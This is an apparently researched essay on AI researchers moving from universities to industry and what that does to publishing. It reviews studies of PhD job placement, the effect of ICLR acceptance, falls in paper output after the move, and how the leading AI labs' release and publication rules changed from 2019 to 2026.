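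The trend has since turned for AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives figures from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. In 2011, 64 new AI PhDs went to industry and 63 to academia. Industry's lead then grew much larger until 2022.

| First job of new AI PhDs, US and Canada | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
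| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Industry's share of the three | 77% | 65% |

Stanford HAI's charts show that the share of graduates entering industry fell while the number stayed flat, although Stanford HAI writes in the chapter's highlights that the share "has stayed flat". Of the 80 additional graduates, 66 went into academia. Stanford HAI concludes that the figures cast doubt on a "brain drain" from universities.

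They do challenge it for first jobs, but the survey does not follow people after that, and the charts do not separate professorships from temporary postdoctoral posts. The change is also consistent with companies becoming pickier. New graduates of all kinds made up 7 percent of large technology companies' hires in 2024, less than half their share in 2019, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026). If companies now prefer researchers with a track record, more PhDs will start in a university and leave later, and Stanford HAI's figures would improve even as universities lost more experienced people.

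### What one accepted paper does

In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, each additional paper at an AI conference before graduation was associated with a half-percentage-point higher chance of starting work at a top firm, an increase of about 7 percent over the average chance. Papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs. This pattern cannot show that the papers themselves got anyone a job, because good researchers write more papers and people who want to work at Google may choose AI for that reason.

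To test that, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences. It posts every submission online, including rejected ones, with the reviews and final decision. Three or four reviewers score each paper, and then an editor decides. Most papers with an average score below 5 were rejected and more than 80 percent of those above 6.5 were accepted. Between those scores, the decision depended a lot on the editor, so acceptance was partly luck. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, a second editor rejected 60 percent of the papers that a first had accepted.

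The economists took people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020 and did not work at a top firm the year before. If A is the share of accepted authors working at a top firm and R is the same share among rejected authors, the effect of acceptance is the difference between two changes:

effect = (A after − A before) − (R after − R before)

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected all AI researchers, such as a hiring boom. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, and as they stood they probably wouldn't have. The average score was 6.5 for accepted authors and 4.4 for rejected ones. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore gave each rejected author a weight

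w = p / (1 − p)

where *p* is the estimated probability that an author with those reviews, that age, sex and education, and that record of jobs and papers would get in. A rejected author with a *p* of 0.8 counts as four people, and one with a *p* of 0.2 counts as a quarter of a person. They chose the estimates so that the weighted averages of the two groups came out equal on these characteristics.

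In the weighted comparison, acceptance raised the chance of working at a top firm by 2.9 percentage points after one year, 4.5 after two and 6.7 after three. The effect over the whole period depended on where the author had worked before.

| Author's position the year before | Effect of acceptance (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Student or postdoc | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Other university post | 1.7 | 1.0 |
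| Company outside the six | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| All | 4.4 | 1.5 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance. Only the effects for students and postdocs and for the whole group are clearly larger than that. Weighting makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few rejected authors with strong reviews, which roughly doubles the uncertainty. It also left a gap of 0.4 in the average score, because the economists matched the most common and the lowest scores, not the average. Editors can also see merits in a paper that the scores don't reflect. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from better papers rather than from acceptance itself. The unweighted effect was smaller, at 2.4 points, so the plausible range is wide, but every method gave a positive effect.

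For students and postdocs the effect reached 9.4 points by the third year, which fits Williams's suggestion that scientists value publishing partly because it helps their careers. Companies that restrict publication still use published work to decide whom to hire.

Some of the hiring seems to happen at the conference. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor ICLR, which gets them a booth and a chance to meet the authors. Among students and postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of joining one of the smaller sponsors within a year by about one percentage point. It had no effect on the chance of joining companies that sponsored ICLR only the year before or the year after.

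None of this can explain why more people leave universities than before. If a firm hires the same number of researchers every year, an accepted paper changes who gets the jobs, not how many there are. The ICLR study is evidence about how firms choose researchers. They choose early, often before a researcher has held a permanent university post.

### Men and women

Acceptance at ICLR had different effects on the 2,354 men and 728 women who were students or postdocs. Men became more likely to work at a top firm, by 1.8 percentage points in the year of the conference and 9.4 points three years later, but no more likely to get a tenure-track post. Women's chance of working at a top firm rose by 2.8 points at first, but the effect then varied between −3 and 2 points. Their chance of getting a tenure-track post rose by 4 points in the year of the conference and by 7 over the next two years.

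The data include few women, and the estimates for them are noisy. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities may have been trying harder to recruit women, but with their data they cannot distinguish this explanation from differences in what men and women wanted or in what firms offered them.

The payroll data show the same pattern over a longer period. Between the early 2000s and 2020, the share of women among AI researchers rose from 16 to 29 percent in universities and from 19 to 23 percent in industry. Among the top tenth of earners in industry, the share of women was almost unchanged, at 12 percent. Men have therefore made up more of the researchers moving into the best-paid company jobs, while universities have kept or attracted more of the women.

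### Professors

Professors leave in much smaller numbers than students and postdocs. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented 211 AI faculty members who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. That is about 14 a year. Of these professors, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. Each may have been training several students, so the head count understates the loss to universities.

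Some AI researchers work outside academia without leaving their university. In the payroll data, 9.9 percent of AI researchers whose main job was at a university also had a job outside academia between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5 percent did between 2017 and 2021. Second jobs brought in 6.3 percent of their earnings in the first period and 7.6 percent in the second, while the figures for scientists in general were flat. These are undercounts because unemployment insurance records do not include consulting fees. They also leave out people whose company job paid more than their university job, whom the study counts as having left.

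Before ChatGPT, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep a part-time university post, as Yann LeCun did at New York University. Professors quoted in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether this had changed, and neither side gave numbers. Some saw no decline in joint posts, while Bari, of New York University, thought fierce competition for talent had made them rarer.

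Most of the departures reported in 2026 are of a different kind. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张) reports that the technology news site The Information counted several well-known professors who joined AI companies between March and July. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), in the Washington Post, reports on four more, three of them economists.

| Researcher | Field | Company | Reported position at the university |
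|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmi Koyejo, Stanford | Computer science | Meta | Unclear whether he will go on teaching |
| Bo Li, Illinois | Computer science | Meta | Not stated |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Physics | Anthropic | Not stated |
| Rahul Jain, Southern California | Machine learning | Google DeepMind | On leave |
| Jacob Tsimerman, Toronto | Mathematics | OpenAI | On leave |
| Alexander Imas, Chicago | Economics | Google | On leave |
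| Chad Jones, Stanford | Economics | Anthropic | On leave |
| Anton Korinek, Virginia | Economics | Anthropic | On leave |

Five of the eight are on leave, and neither report describes any of them as having resigned. Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the most prestigious award in mathematics. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, where Jones teaches, has said she worries about losing faculty to AI companies. Another professor at the school, Andrew Hall, is away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

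Both studies can miss people like the economists and the mathematician. Akcigit and colleagues would not count a professor who publishes mainly in economics as an AI researcher, and Miserocchi and colleagues include only people with papers at computer science conferences. AI companies now recruit from subjects that neither dataset covers, so even an updated version of either study would miss some of their hires.

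It is hard to tell from lists of names how much faster professors are leaving. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that departures had risen sharply in 2026. The Atlantic, as cited by 爱范儿, roughly counted more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. This count is not directly comparable with Gofman and Jin's 211 departures in 15 years. The Atlantic included professors regardless of when they had joined the four companies, and some still have a university post. Gofman and Jin counted departures to all companies, but only in one region and one field.

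Professors on leave resign partly for money, but Gonzalez gave another reason. He expects most of his colleagues who went to AI labs on leave to stay there, because it would be very hard to give up a company's computing resources and go back to supervising students with little equipment. The payroll data roughly match his forecast. They show that 70 percent of those who left between 2001 and 2021 were still in industry five years later, although that figure includes many people who never had a professorship to return to. University leave usually lasts a year or two, so most of the professors who went on leave in 2026 will have to decide by 2028 whether to return.

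## What researchers publish after they move

AI researchers publish far fewer papers after they leave a university for a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that output had fallen about 65 percent three years after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues, who studied only people joining six large technology companies, found a fall of 57 percent after five years. Companies nevertheless publish a larger share of AI papers than they did in 2001, because they employ many more of the researchers.

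Everyone in both comparisons had moved by 2018, when most of the leading company labs still let their researchers publish. Publication bans can therefore explain only part of the fall, and neither study can show how much further it went once companies began to withhold more.

### Papers and patents

Akcigit and colleagues used the same kind of event study for papers as for pay. They again compared people who left for industry with people who changed universities between 2004 and 2018, from three years before the move to three years after. People who never moved would have been a worse comparison group, because anybody who changes jobs loses some working time and people willing to move may differ from those who are not.

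For each person and year, the regression is

output = person effect + effect of field, age and year + β(τ)

The person effect controls for lasting differences, such as one researcher always having written more than another. The next term controls for whatever happened that year to all movers of the same age in the same field. β(τ) is then the gap between the two groups τ years from the move, beyond any gap that already existed. Akcigit and colleagues left out the year just before the move, when people may be busy looking for a job, and used the year before that as the baseline. They also required four years on a university payroll before the move and four years off it from the move onwards, so the results do not cover people who soon came back.

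The model for counts of papers and patents uses a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of −1.04 means that output is exp(−1.04) = 0.35 times what it would otherwise have been, a fall of 65 percent.

| Years after the move | Papers: coefficient | Papers: change | Patents: coefficient | Patents: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | −25% | 1.23 | +242% |
| 1 | −0.68 | −49% | 2.59 | +1,233% |
| 2 | −0.90 | −59% | 2.00 | +639% |
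| 3 | −1.04 | −65% | 1.84 | +530% |

The rise in patents looks dramatic because the starting level was so low. Before the move, those who left for industry averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years, and a 6.3-fold increase would bring that to about 0.38. They had also been writing 2.09 papers a year, which a 65 percent fall would reduce to about 0.74. If their output would otherwise have stayed level, they gave up roughly four papers for each extra patent. The patent estimate is very uncertain, and the true increase could be anything from about twofold to eighteenfold. The estimated fall in papers has a much narrower range, from 57 to 71 percent.

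Few of these researchers replaced papers with patents. In the baseline year, 65 percent of them published, and three years after the move that share was 30 percentage points lower than expected from the comparison group. The share with a patent in a given year rose 6 points, from 4 percent to about 10 percent.

Some of the fall may come from how the researchers matched papers to people, since they searched only near the institution named on each paper. A scientist in a company's New York office whose papers list its Californian headquarters could be missed while still publishing.

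Miserocchi and colleagues matched authors to career profiles instead, which should avoid this problem. They took 30,288 researchers whose first observed move was to one of the six companies or to a tenure-track post, and counted their papers at computer science conferences in the five years before and after the move.

| Papers per person per year | Year before joining a top firm | Loss five years after | Change |
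|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 0.495 | 0.282 | −57% |
| AI | 0.214 | 0.099 | −46% |
| Other areas | 0.280 | 0.183 | −65% |

Most of the loss came early. Two years after the move it had already reached 0.232 papers a year.

Before they moved, the researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data who left for industry had written fewer papers than those who changed universities, 2.09 a year against 3.39. In Miserocchi and colleagues' data, the people bound for top firms had written more than the future professors, especially in AI. The difference makes sense because "industry" in the payroll data includes hospitals and banks, while the six companies could choose strong publishers. The two studies made different comparisons but found similar falls in publishing, so a quirk of either dataset is unlikely to be responsible.

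It is harder to rule out that people moved because they were ready to stop publishing. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before the move, but this test cannot detect a decision to stop publishing that someone made when accepting the job. Sauermann and Roach's survey showed that many doctoral candidates would give up publishing without extra pay, and such people would probably have published less in a university too. But they would have found it harder to keep a research post there, so some would have left academic science anyway.

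### A thousand missing papers

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year, and 1,978 in other areas of computer science, go unpublished because researchers choose top firms over universities. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and give only the totals, but their yearly figures allow a reader to rebuild it. In years one to five after the move, the loss of AI papers per person was 0.065, 0.080, 0.085, 0.092 and 0.099, an average of 0.084. The average for other areas was 0.158. Multiplying both by the same number of people, about 12,500, reproduces both totals almost exactly:

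12,500 × 0.084 = 1,050

12,500 × 0.158 = 1,975

Each researcher who moved accounts for only about one missing AI paper every twelve years, but the total is large because so many did. For comparison, the NeurIPS conference accepted about 1,400 papers in 2019.

Miserocchi and colleagues name two biases that work in opposite directions. Researchers who hope to join a top firm may write more than usual beforehand to get noticed. If so, their output would have dropped somewhat even at a university, and the estimate is too high. The output of future top-firm employees was also rising faster than that of future professors. If that growth would have continued at a university, they would have written more than the calculation assumes, and the estimate is too low.

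The estimate also looks too high for other reasons. The comparison group is people who got tenure-track jobs, who must publish to keep them. Only 15 percent of those who earned PhDs in 2020 had such a job three years later, so the people who joined top firms could not all have become professors. When a strong candidate turns down a professorship, the university usually hires somebody else, who also writes papers. Counting person by person also counts joint papers more than once. If two colleagues leave and a paper they would have written together never appears, the count records two missing papers.

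The estimate leaves out students, which, by contrast, makes the loss look smaller. When a professor leaves, the loss includes their own papers and some that their future students would have written.

### Why companies' share of papers still rose

Akcigit and colleagues found that industry's share of AI papers rose from 27 to 32 percent over the two decades, while its share of AI patents rose from 86 to 95 percent. Industry's share of papers grew despite a 65 percent fall in papers per person because its share of AI researchers rose much faster, from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

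Let *n* be industry's share of researchers and *s* its share of papers. The output of the average industry researcher, relative to the average university researcher, is

q = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [n / (1 − n)]

At the start this was (27/73) ÷ (48/52) = 0.40, and at the end (32/68) ÷ (68/32) = 0.22.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's share of AI researchers | 48% | 68% |
| Industry's share of AI papers | 27% | 32% |
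| Papers per industry researcher, as a multiple of papers per university researcher | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Industry researchers therefore went from publishing 40 percent as much as university researchers to just over a fifth as much. If the ratio had stayed at 40 percent, industry would have published about 46 percent of AI papers by the end instead of 32 percent.

This calculation only compares the two sectors, so the ratio could also have fallen because university researchers published more. It also depends on who counts as an AI researcher. A student who writes one paper on computer vision and then spends ten years as a software engineer stays in the data for all ten years. As companies hired more such graduates, their average number of papers per person would have fallen even if their researchers had published as much as before. The event study has the same problem, since some people who move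 take jobs that involve no research. The public then loses a researcher's papers, but the company is not keeping any findings secret.

### Which papers disappear

The fall varied by subject. Five years after joining a top firm, researchers published 46 percent fewer papers at AI conferences and 56 percent fewer on the infrastructure behind AI, such as databases and networks. The fall was 77 percent in a group that includes software engineering and robotics, and 86.5 percent in one that covers security, computational biology and user interface design. The last fall was from a very small base of about one paper per person every 24 years.

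Miserocchi and colleagues worry most about robotics, software testing and security, because in these fields outsiders check whether systems are safe. A researcher who tested surgical robots at a university may do the same work at a company, but hospitals cannot read the results unless the company publishes them.

Within AI, the fall was largest in computer vision and at general AI conferences, and smallest in research on language. Miserocchi and colleagues suspect that most of the decline comes from companies keeping results to themselves. They suggest that language research declined less because companies had a particular advantage there, in data and computing, and put more effort into it. The data cannot distinguish research that was never published from research that was never done.

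Miserocchi and colleagues called a paper high-impact if its citations over three years put it in the top tenth. After the move, people at top firms became more likely than new professors to produce a high-impact AI paper, and less likely to produce one in other areas. The increase in AI was 50 percent after five years, but only 0.8 percent of these researchers had such a paper in the year before the move, so the rise amounts to four more people in every thousand. In some years after the move, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The share who published anything that other papers cited fell by 11 percentage points from 26 percent, a much larger and more certain change.

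Researchers in industry may publish less because companies write up only their better work. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) suggested this after finding that AI researchers in industry wrote fewer papers than academics but received about twice as many citations per paper. If so, the public loses mainly minor papers, but these include failed attempts, checks of other people's results and small improvements, which outsiders need to judge whether a striking result holds up.

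### Citations, novelty and range of topics

Citations measure attention, which a company's name attracts. To separate the effect of the job from a researcher's talent, Jurowetzki and colleagues paired each researcher who moved to industry with a similar one who stayed in a university, matching on field, gender, papers and citations. They ranked researchers each year by citations, from 0 for the least cited to 100 for the most. Those who moved initially gained about 8 points relative to their counterparts, then lost about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the advantage would last around eleven years.

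This study identified each person's employer from the address on their papers, so the result describes only the people who kept publishing. It mostly misses the fall in output seen in the payroll data.

Jurowetzki returned to the question with partly different co-authors in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), and the result was less favourable to companies. Researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved. The study covered 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of research on that question. The study also found that papers became less disruptive the longer their authors stayed in industry. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. The inventory lists another study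 in which the share of disruptive papers across science fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, so some decline would be likely in any career.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, seem at first to contradict this. They sorted AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 into those by university teams, company teams and mixed teams. Papers from company teams were on average 42 percent more disruptive than those from university teams. Among papers published in 2015, those from company teams were also about 74 percent more likely to be in the most cited tenth.

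University teams did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues measured by how unusual a paper's combination of references is. A paper that cites works rarely cited together probably joins ideas that few people have joined before. In 2020, the typical university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the typical company paper. Working with a company brought academics more citations, but the joint papers were less novel than papers written only by academics.

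The two findings on disruption can both be true because Liang and colleagues compared papers by different people, while Jurowetzki's 2025 study followed researchers through their careers. Companies recruit people whose work is already influential. In the 2021 data, researchers who moved averaged 4.2 citations per paper, compared with 1.3 for those who stayed in universities. A company can therefore publish more influential papers than a university even if each person it hires becomes less influential after moving. Liang and colleagues also found that company teams cite one another more than expected, which adds to their citation counts.

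They also looked at 173 notable models. In 2022, company teams produced 25 of them and university teams produced two. The list favours companies, because a model had to be in use in large projects to be included, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

Companies also work on a narrower range of subjects. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the variety of topics in AI preprints on arXiv, using software that infers topics from the words in a text. The variety had recently stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied than university research and more influential. It concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and neglected other methods, the social effects of AI, and uses in areas such as health. Houssard cites this study and one by Frank as evidence that AI research increasingly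 concentrates on a few tasks and methods, especially when companies do it alone or with universities.

Klinger and colleagues think that variety matters even when one method is clearly ahead. Individual researchers are rewarded for working on the leading method, but the field benefits if some people keep working on the alternatives. Deep learning was once such an alternative. Many of its main ideas date from the 1950s to the 1980s but became practical at scale only in the 2010s, when suitable hardware and data existed.

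Klinger and colleagues' argument against relying too heavily on deep learning has lost some force since 2020. They cited weaknesses such as its poor performance outside its training data, but the method has since advanced much further than most of its critics expected, so concentrating on it looks less like a mistake. Their point about neglected subjects is stronger, because success in language models does not replace missing research on health or social effects.

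Companies may hire people who already work on the subjects they want, so the study does not show that companies change what people work on. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that in any given year, academics who had published on deep learning were about 76 percent more likely than others to move to industry. After accounting for citations, output and contacts, they were only 19 percent more likely. Companies do sometimes steer people directly. Timnit Gebru, who jointly led Google's team on AI ethics, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models.

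### What paper counts leave out

Some of what company researchers make public never appears as a paper. Jurowetzki and colleagues note that the first popular deep learning frameworks, Theano and Caffe, came out of universities and were then displaced by Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. An engineer who spent three years improving PyTorch might have no papers from that work, even though thousands of published experiments depend on it. Counting only papers would make it seem that this engineer had stopped contributing to public science.

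This objection applies strongly to a small group. Few of the researchers who moved built widely used frameworks, and many of the others worked on products or internal tools that outsiders could not see. Downloadable model weights raise a similar problem, but most were released after the period either study covers. A researcher who helps release an open-weight model today contributes more to public science than a paper count measures, though outsiders may still not learn how the company trained it.

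Blog posts and company reports are a weaker substitute for papers. A blog post usually leaves out the settings and data needed to repeat the work, and no reviewer has asked for them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen since 2020, and suggests that large companies may be turning to their own channels. If so, counts of conference papers exaggerate how much less these companies publish. The payroll study is less exposed to this problem because its source for papers, Microsoft Academic Graph, includes preprints as well as conference and journal papers. The study still found a fall of 65 percent.

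Ideas also spread when people change jobs, including many that would never have appeared in a paper. Large companies may deliberately limit this. In a working paper, the economists Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that these companies sometimes hire and keep leading researchers mainly so that competitors cannot have them. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, a commentary from the International Center for Law & Economics, introduces the theory with Ronald Coase's complaint that when economists don't understand a business practice, they explain it as monopoly.

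Few researchers at the largest companies go back to universities, so even where staff move freely, what they know mostly stays among companies. A rival lab can hire someone who knows how a model was trained, but a university that wants to check the result usually has only what the company has published.

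## How company release rules changed from 2019 to 2026

Outsiders who want to check a company's work depend on what it releases, and the leading labs changed their release rules several times between 2019 and 2026. Some of the changes appear in the companies' own documents. Others are public only because employees, or people close to a negotiation, spoke anonymously to reporters. These sources can reveal rules a company would never announce, but they may have a grievance, and few of them see the whole company.

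| Date | Company | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months | OpenAI's announcements |
| March 2023 | OpenAI | Left GPT-4's size, data and training method out of its report | The report |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Set out a policy of generally not publishing work on capabilities | Anthropic's statement |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Published AlphaFold 3 without its code | The paper |
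| April 2025 | Google DeepMind | Six-month embargo and extra approvals for some papers | Unnamed staff; the company confirmed only that it was updating its policies |
| July 2025 | Meta | Became more cautious about open releases | A public letter by Mark Zuckerberg |
| October 2025 | Meta | Extra review of research papers | Unnamed staff |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Moved most AlphaFold authors to other work | Press analysis; the company confirmed the moves |
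| October 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sought control over what outside evaluators publish | Unnamed sources; both companies dispute parts of the account |
| November 2026 | Google DeepMind | Staff objected to a ban on criticizing the company | Unnamed staff |

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. The company released a paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset of text from about 8 million web pages. It said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam.

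OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between stages it asked outside researchers to look for harm. A group at Cornell had people rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07, so the full model's text was only slightly more convincing than that of the next largest. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

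Many academics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and gained publicity by doing so. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two Brown University graduates, trained a copy of the full-size model for about $50,000 of cloud computing and posted the weights. They could do this because the paper described the design and how OpenAI had gathered its data. A determined attacker could have done the same, so withholding the weights would have delayed one by months at most. But OpenAI had given a specific reason for the restriction, tested it, and lifted the restriction when the results were reassuring. Apart from the dataset and some of the code, GPT-2 ended up about as open as most academic work.

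OpenAI released GPT-3 less openly in 2020. The paper gave the number of weights (175 billion) and the mix of training data, but people could use the model only through a paid online service.

The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 left out much more. Over about 100 pages, OpenAI reported exam scores, known weaknesses and safety tests. It disclosed little about how it had built the model except that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. The report omitted the number of weights, the hardware, the amount of computing, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models as its reasons. It said it planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific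 value of transparency.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason for the moment and that safety would become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to favour openness in its early years. When it was founded in 2015, the company said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, it predicted that it would publish less, but gave only safety and security as reasons.

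The safety argument for withholding details is weaker for GPT-4 than it was for GPT-2. People can write spam with GPT-4 without knowing how many weights it has. These details mainly help other developers, so publishing them is dangerous only if it helps a less careful lab catch up or makes everyone move faster. It may well do so, but the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any useful result in the field. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but set no date for disclosing GPT-4's details. In August 2025 it did release two open-weight models, without their training data.

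Other companies also disclosed less about their best models. By early 2024, Albergotti wrote, Google had shared little about how Gemini, its most advanced family of models, worked. When he asked the chief executive of a major AI company, whom he did not name, whether it would publish papers on its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Daniel Zhang of Stanford said that large technology companies were still publishing many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

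OpenAI may also be restricting research that contains no technical secrets. Wired reported in December 2025, citing four unnamed people, that the company had grown reluctant to publish economic research showing harm from AI, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One of those who left, the economist Tom Cunningham, had told colleagues that his team was under pressure to act as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research. If the allegation is right, neither safety nor trade secrets would justify the restriction, since a study of job losses would not help rivals build a model.

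### Google DeepMind and AlphaFold

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, developed AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. When the lab published AlphaFold2 in *Nature* in 2021, it released the code, and a free database of predicted structures soon followed. In May 2024 the lab published AlphaFold 3 in the same journal with only pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that a computer cannot run. Scientists could use the model through a website that limited daily predictions and excluded commercial work.

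More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter protesting *Nature*'s decision to publish the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, pointing out that reviewers and readers could not test the claims properly. *Nature*'s editors replied that companies do much of today's research and that a journal should find ways to publish it. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company with the same parent as Google, was using AlphaFold 3 commercially. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code and offered the model weights to academics on request. The protest probably helped bring about the release, though DeepMind had already promised, within days of the paper's publication, to release the code.

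The AlphaFold 3 dispute was about one paper, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported a general change in DeepMind's rules, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Looking back at that report in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) writes that, to stop competitors from benefiting, the lab had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, management also refused some papers outright, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad.

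Three former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the lab was reluctant to release studies that revealed trade secrets or contained unfavourable comparisons, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The allegation about comparisons is the more serious, because withholding a training technique leaves a gap in public knowledge, while publishing only favourable comparisons gives readers a false picture. It rests entirely on unnamed people.

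The sources also disagreed about security research. Some staff said DeepMind had blocked work exposing flaws in a competitor's model because publication might look hostile. A person close to the lab told the newspaper that the lab did not block such papers and routinely published them after giving the other company time to fix the flaw.

DeepMind officially replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. It confirmed that the rules changed, but neither confirmed nor denied the six months or the blocked papers.

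The company still publishes research, and its researchers present papers at the main conferences. Its mathematics system AlphaProof appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, and AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, followed in January 2026. Google Research, a sister group, published a new design for networks with long-term memory, called Titans, and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025. Most of this work is not closely related to the methods that make Gemini competitive, as one would expect if the embargo applies mainly to generative AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's own products use Titans.

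The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) quotes Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian start-up that makes AI for science. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind's release of AlphaGenome's code and weights for non-commercial research is some evidence against her view.

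### What a paper goes through before release

Google's internal review is the best documented, mainly because of the dispute that ended in Timnit Gebru's departure in 2020. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, published an email saying that papers needed two weeks of internal review and that Gebru and her colleagues had submitted theirs a day before the conference deadline. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review, one of Dean's criticisms of Gebru's paper. So the written rule was stricter than the practice, and managers could apply it in full when they disliked a paper.

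That December Reuters reported, based on internal web pages and staff accounts, that Google now also required its researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain "sensitive topics", such as software that guesses people's emotions, race or political views. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to present Google's technology in a negative light.

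According to press accounts, DeepMind added rules in 2025 that require researchers to get several approvals before publishing. A paper classed as strategic then waits up to six months. No lab has published a full account of its procedure, so it isn't clear who decides what counts as strategic or whether an author can appeal.

The effect of a six-month embargo depends on whether it blocks submission or only public release. Suppose researchers finish a paper in mid-January, in time for ICML, a leading conference that takes submissions in late January and meets in July. If the embargo blocks submission, they cannot send the paper anywhere until mid-July. By then they have also missed the May deadline for NeurIPS, and the next large conference, ICLR, takes submissions in September and meets the following spring, so the paper would come out about nine months late. If the embargo blocks only public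 release, they can submit as usual and the paper appears in July, when the conference would have presented it anyway. They cannot post a preprint, however, so competitors would learn of the result in July instead of January.

Nine months matters a lot to a young researcher. According to ITdaily, an unnamed source told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish was "a career killer". This is consistent with Miserocchi and colleagues' finding that a single acceptance at ICLR noticeably raised a student's chance of a job at a top firm.

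### The AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors during the previous year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* says the team had reportedly been disbanded, but the company confirmed only that the employees had moved to work on Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Others had gone to Isomorphic Labs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the lab's science work, said that for nine years the strategy had been to pick a grand challenge and solve it. The lab was now also building Gemini-based systems to help scientists in many fields, and perhaps one day to automate parts of their work.

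The newspaper reported that almost a quarter of the original AlphaFold papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company altogether. A month later, Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical staff, counted 13 departures among the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors, or 45 percent, according to Nolan. The two counts cover overlapping but different groups. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and two fellow authors followed him.

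Moving staff can have the same effect as a release rule. A biologist who works on enzymes can probably still publish, whereas one who moves to Gemini joins the part of Google DeepMind where the embargo is strictest. The number of staff moving to each area is not public, so the effect on openness could be small. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) describes a general sense that science has become a lower priority than it was just before ChatGPT, though the lab still has a large team applying AI to science.

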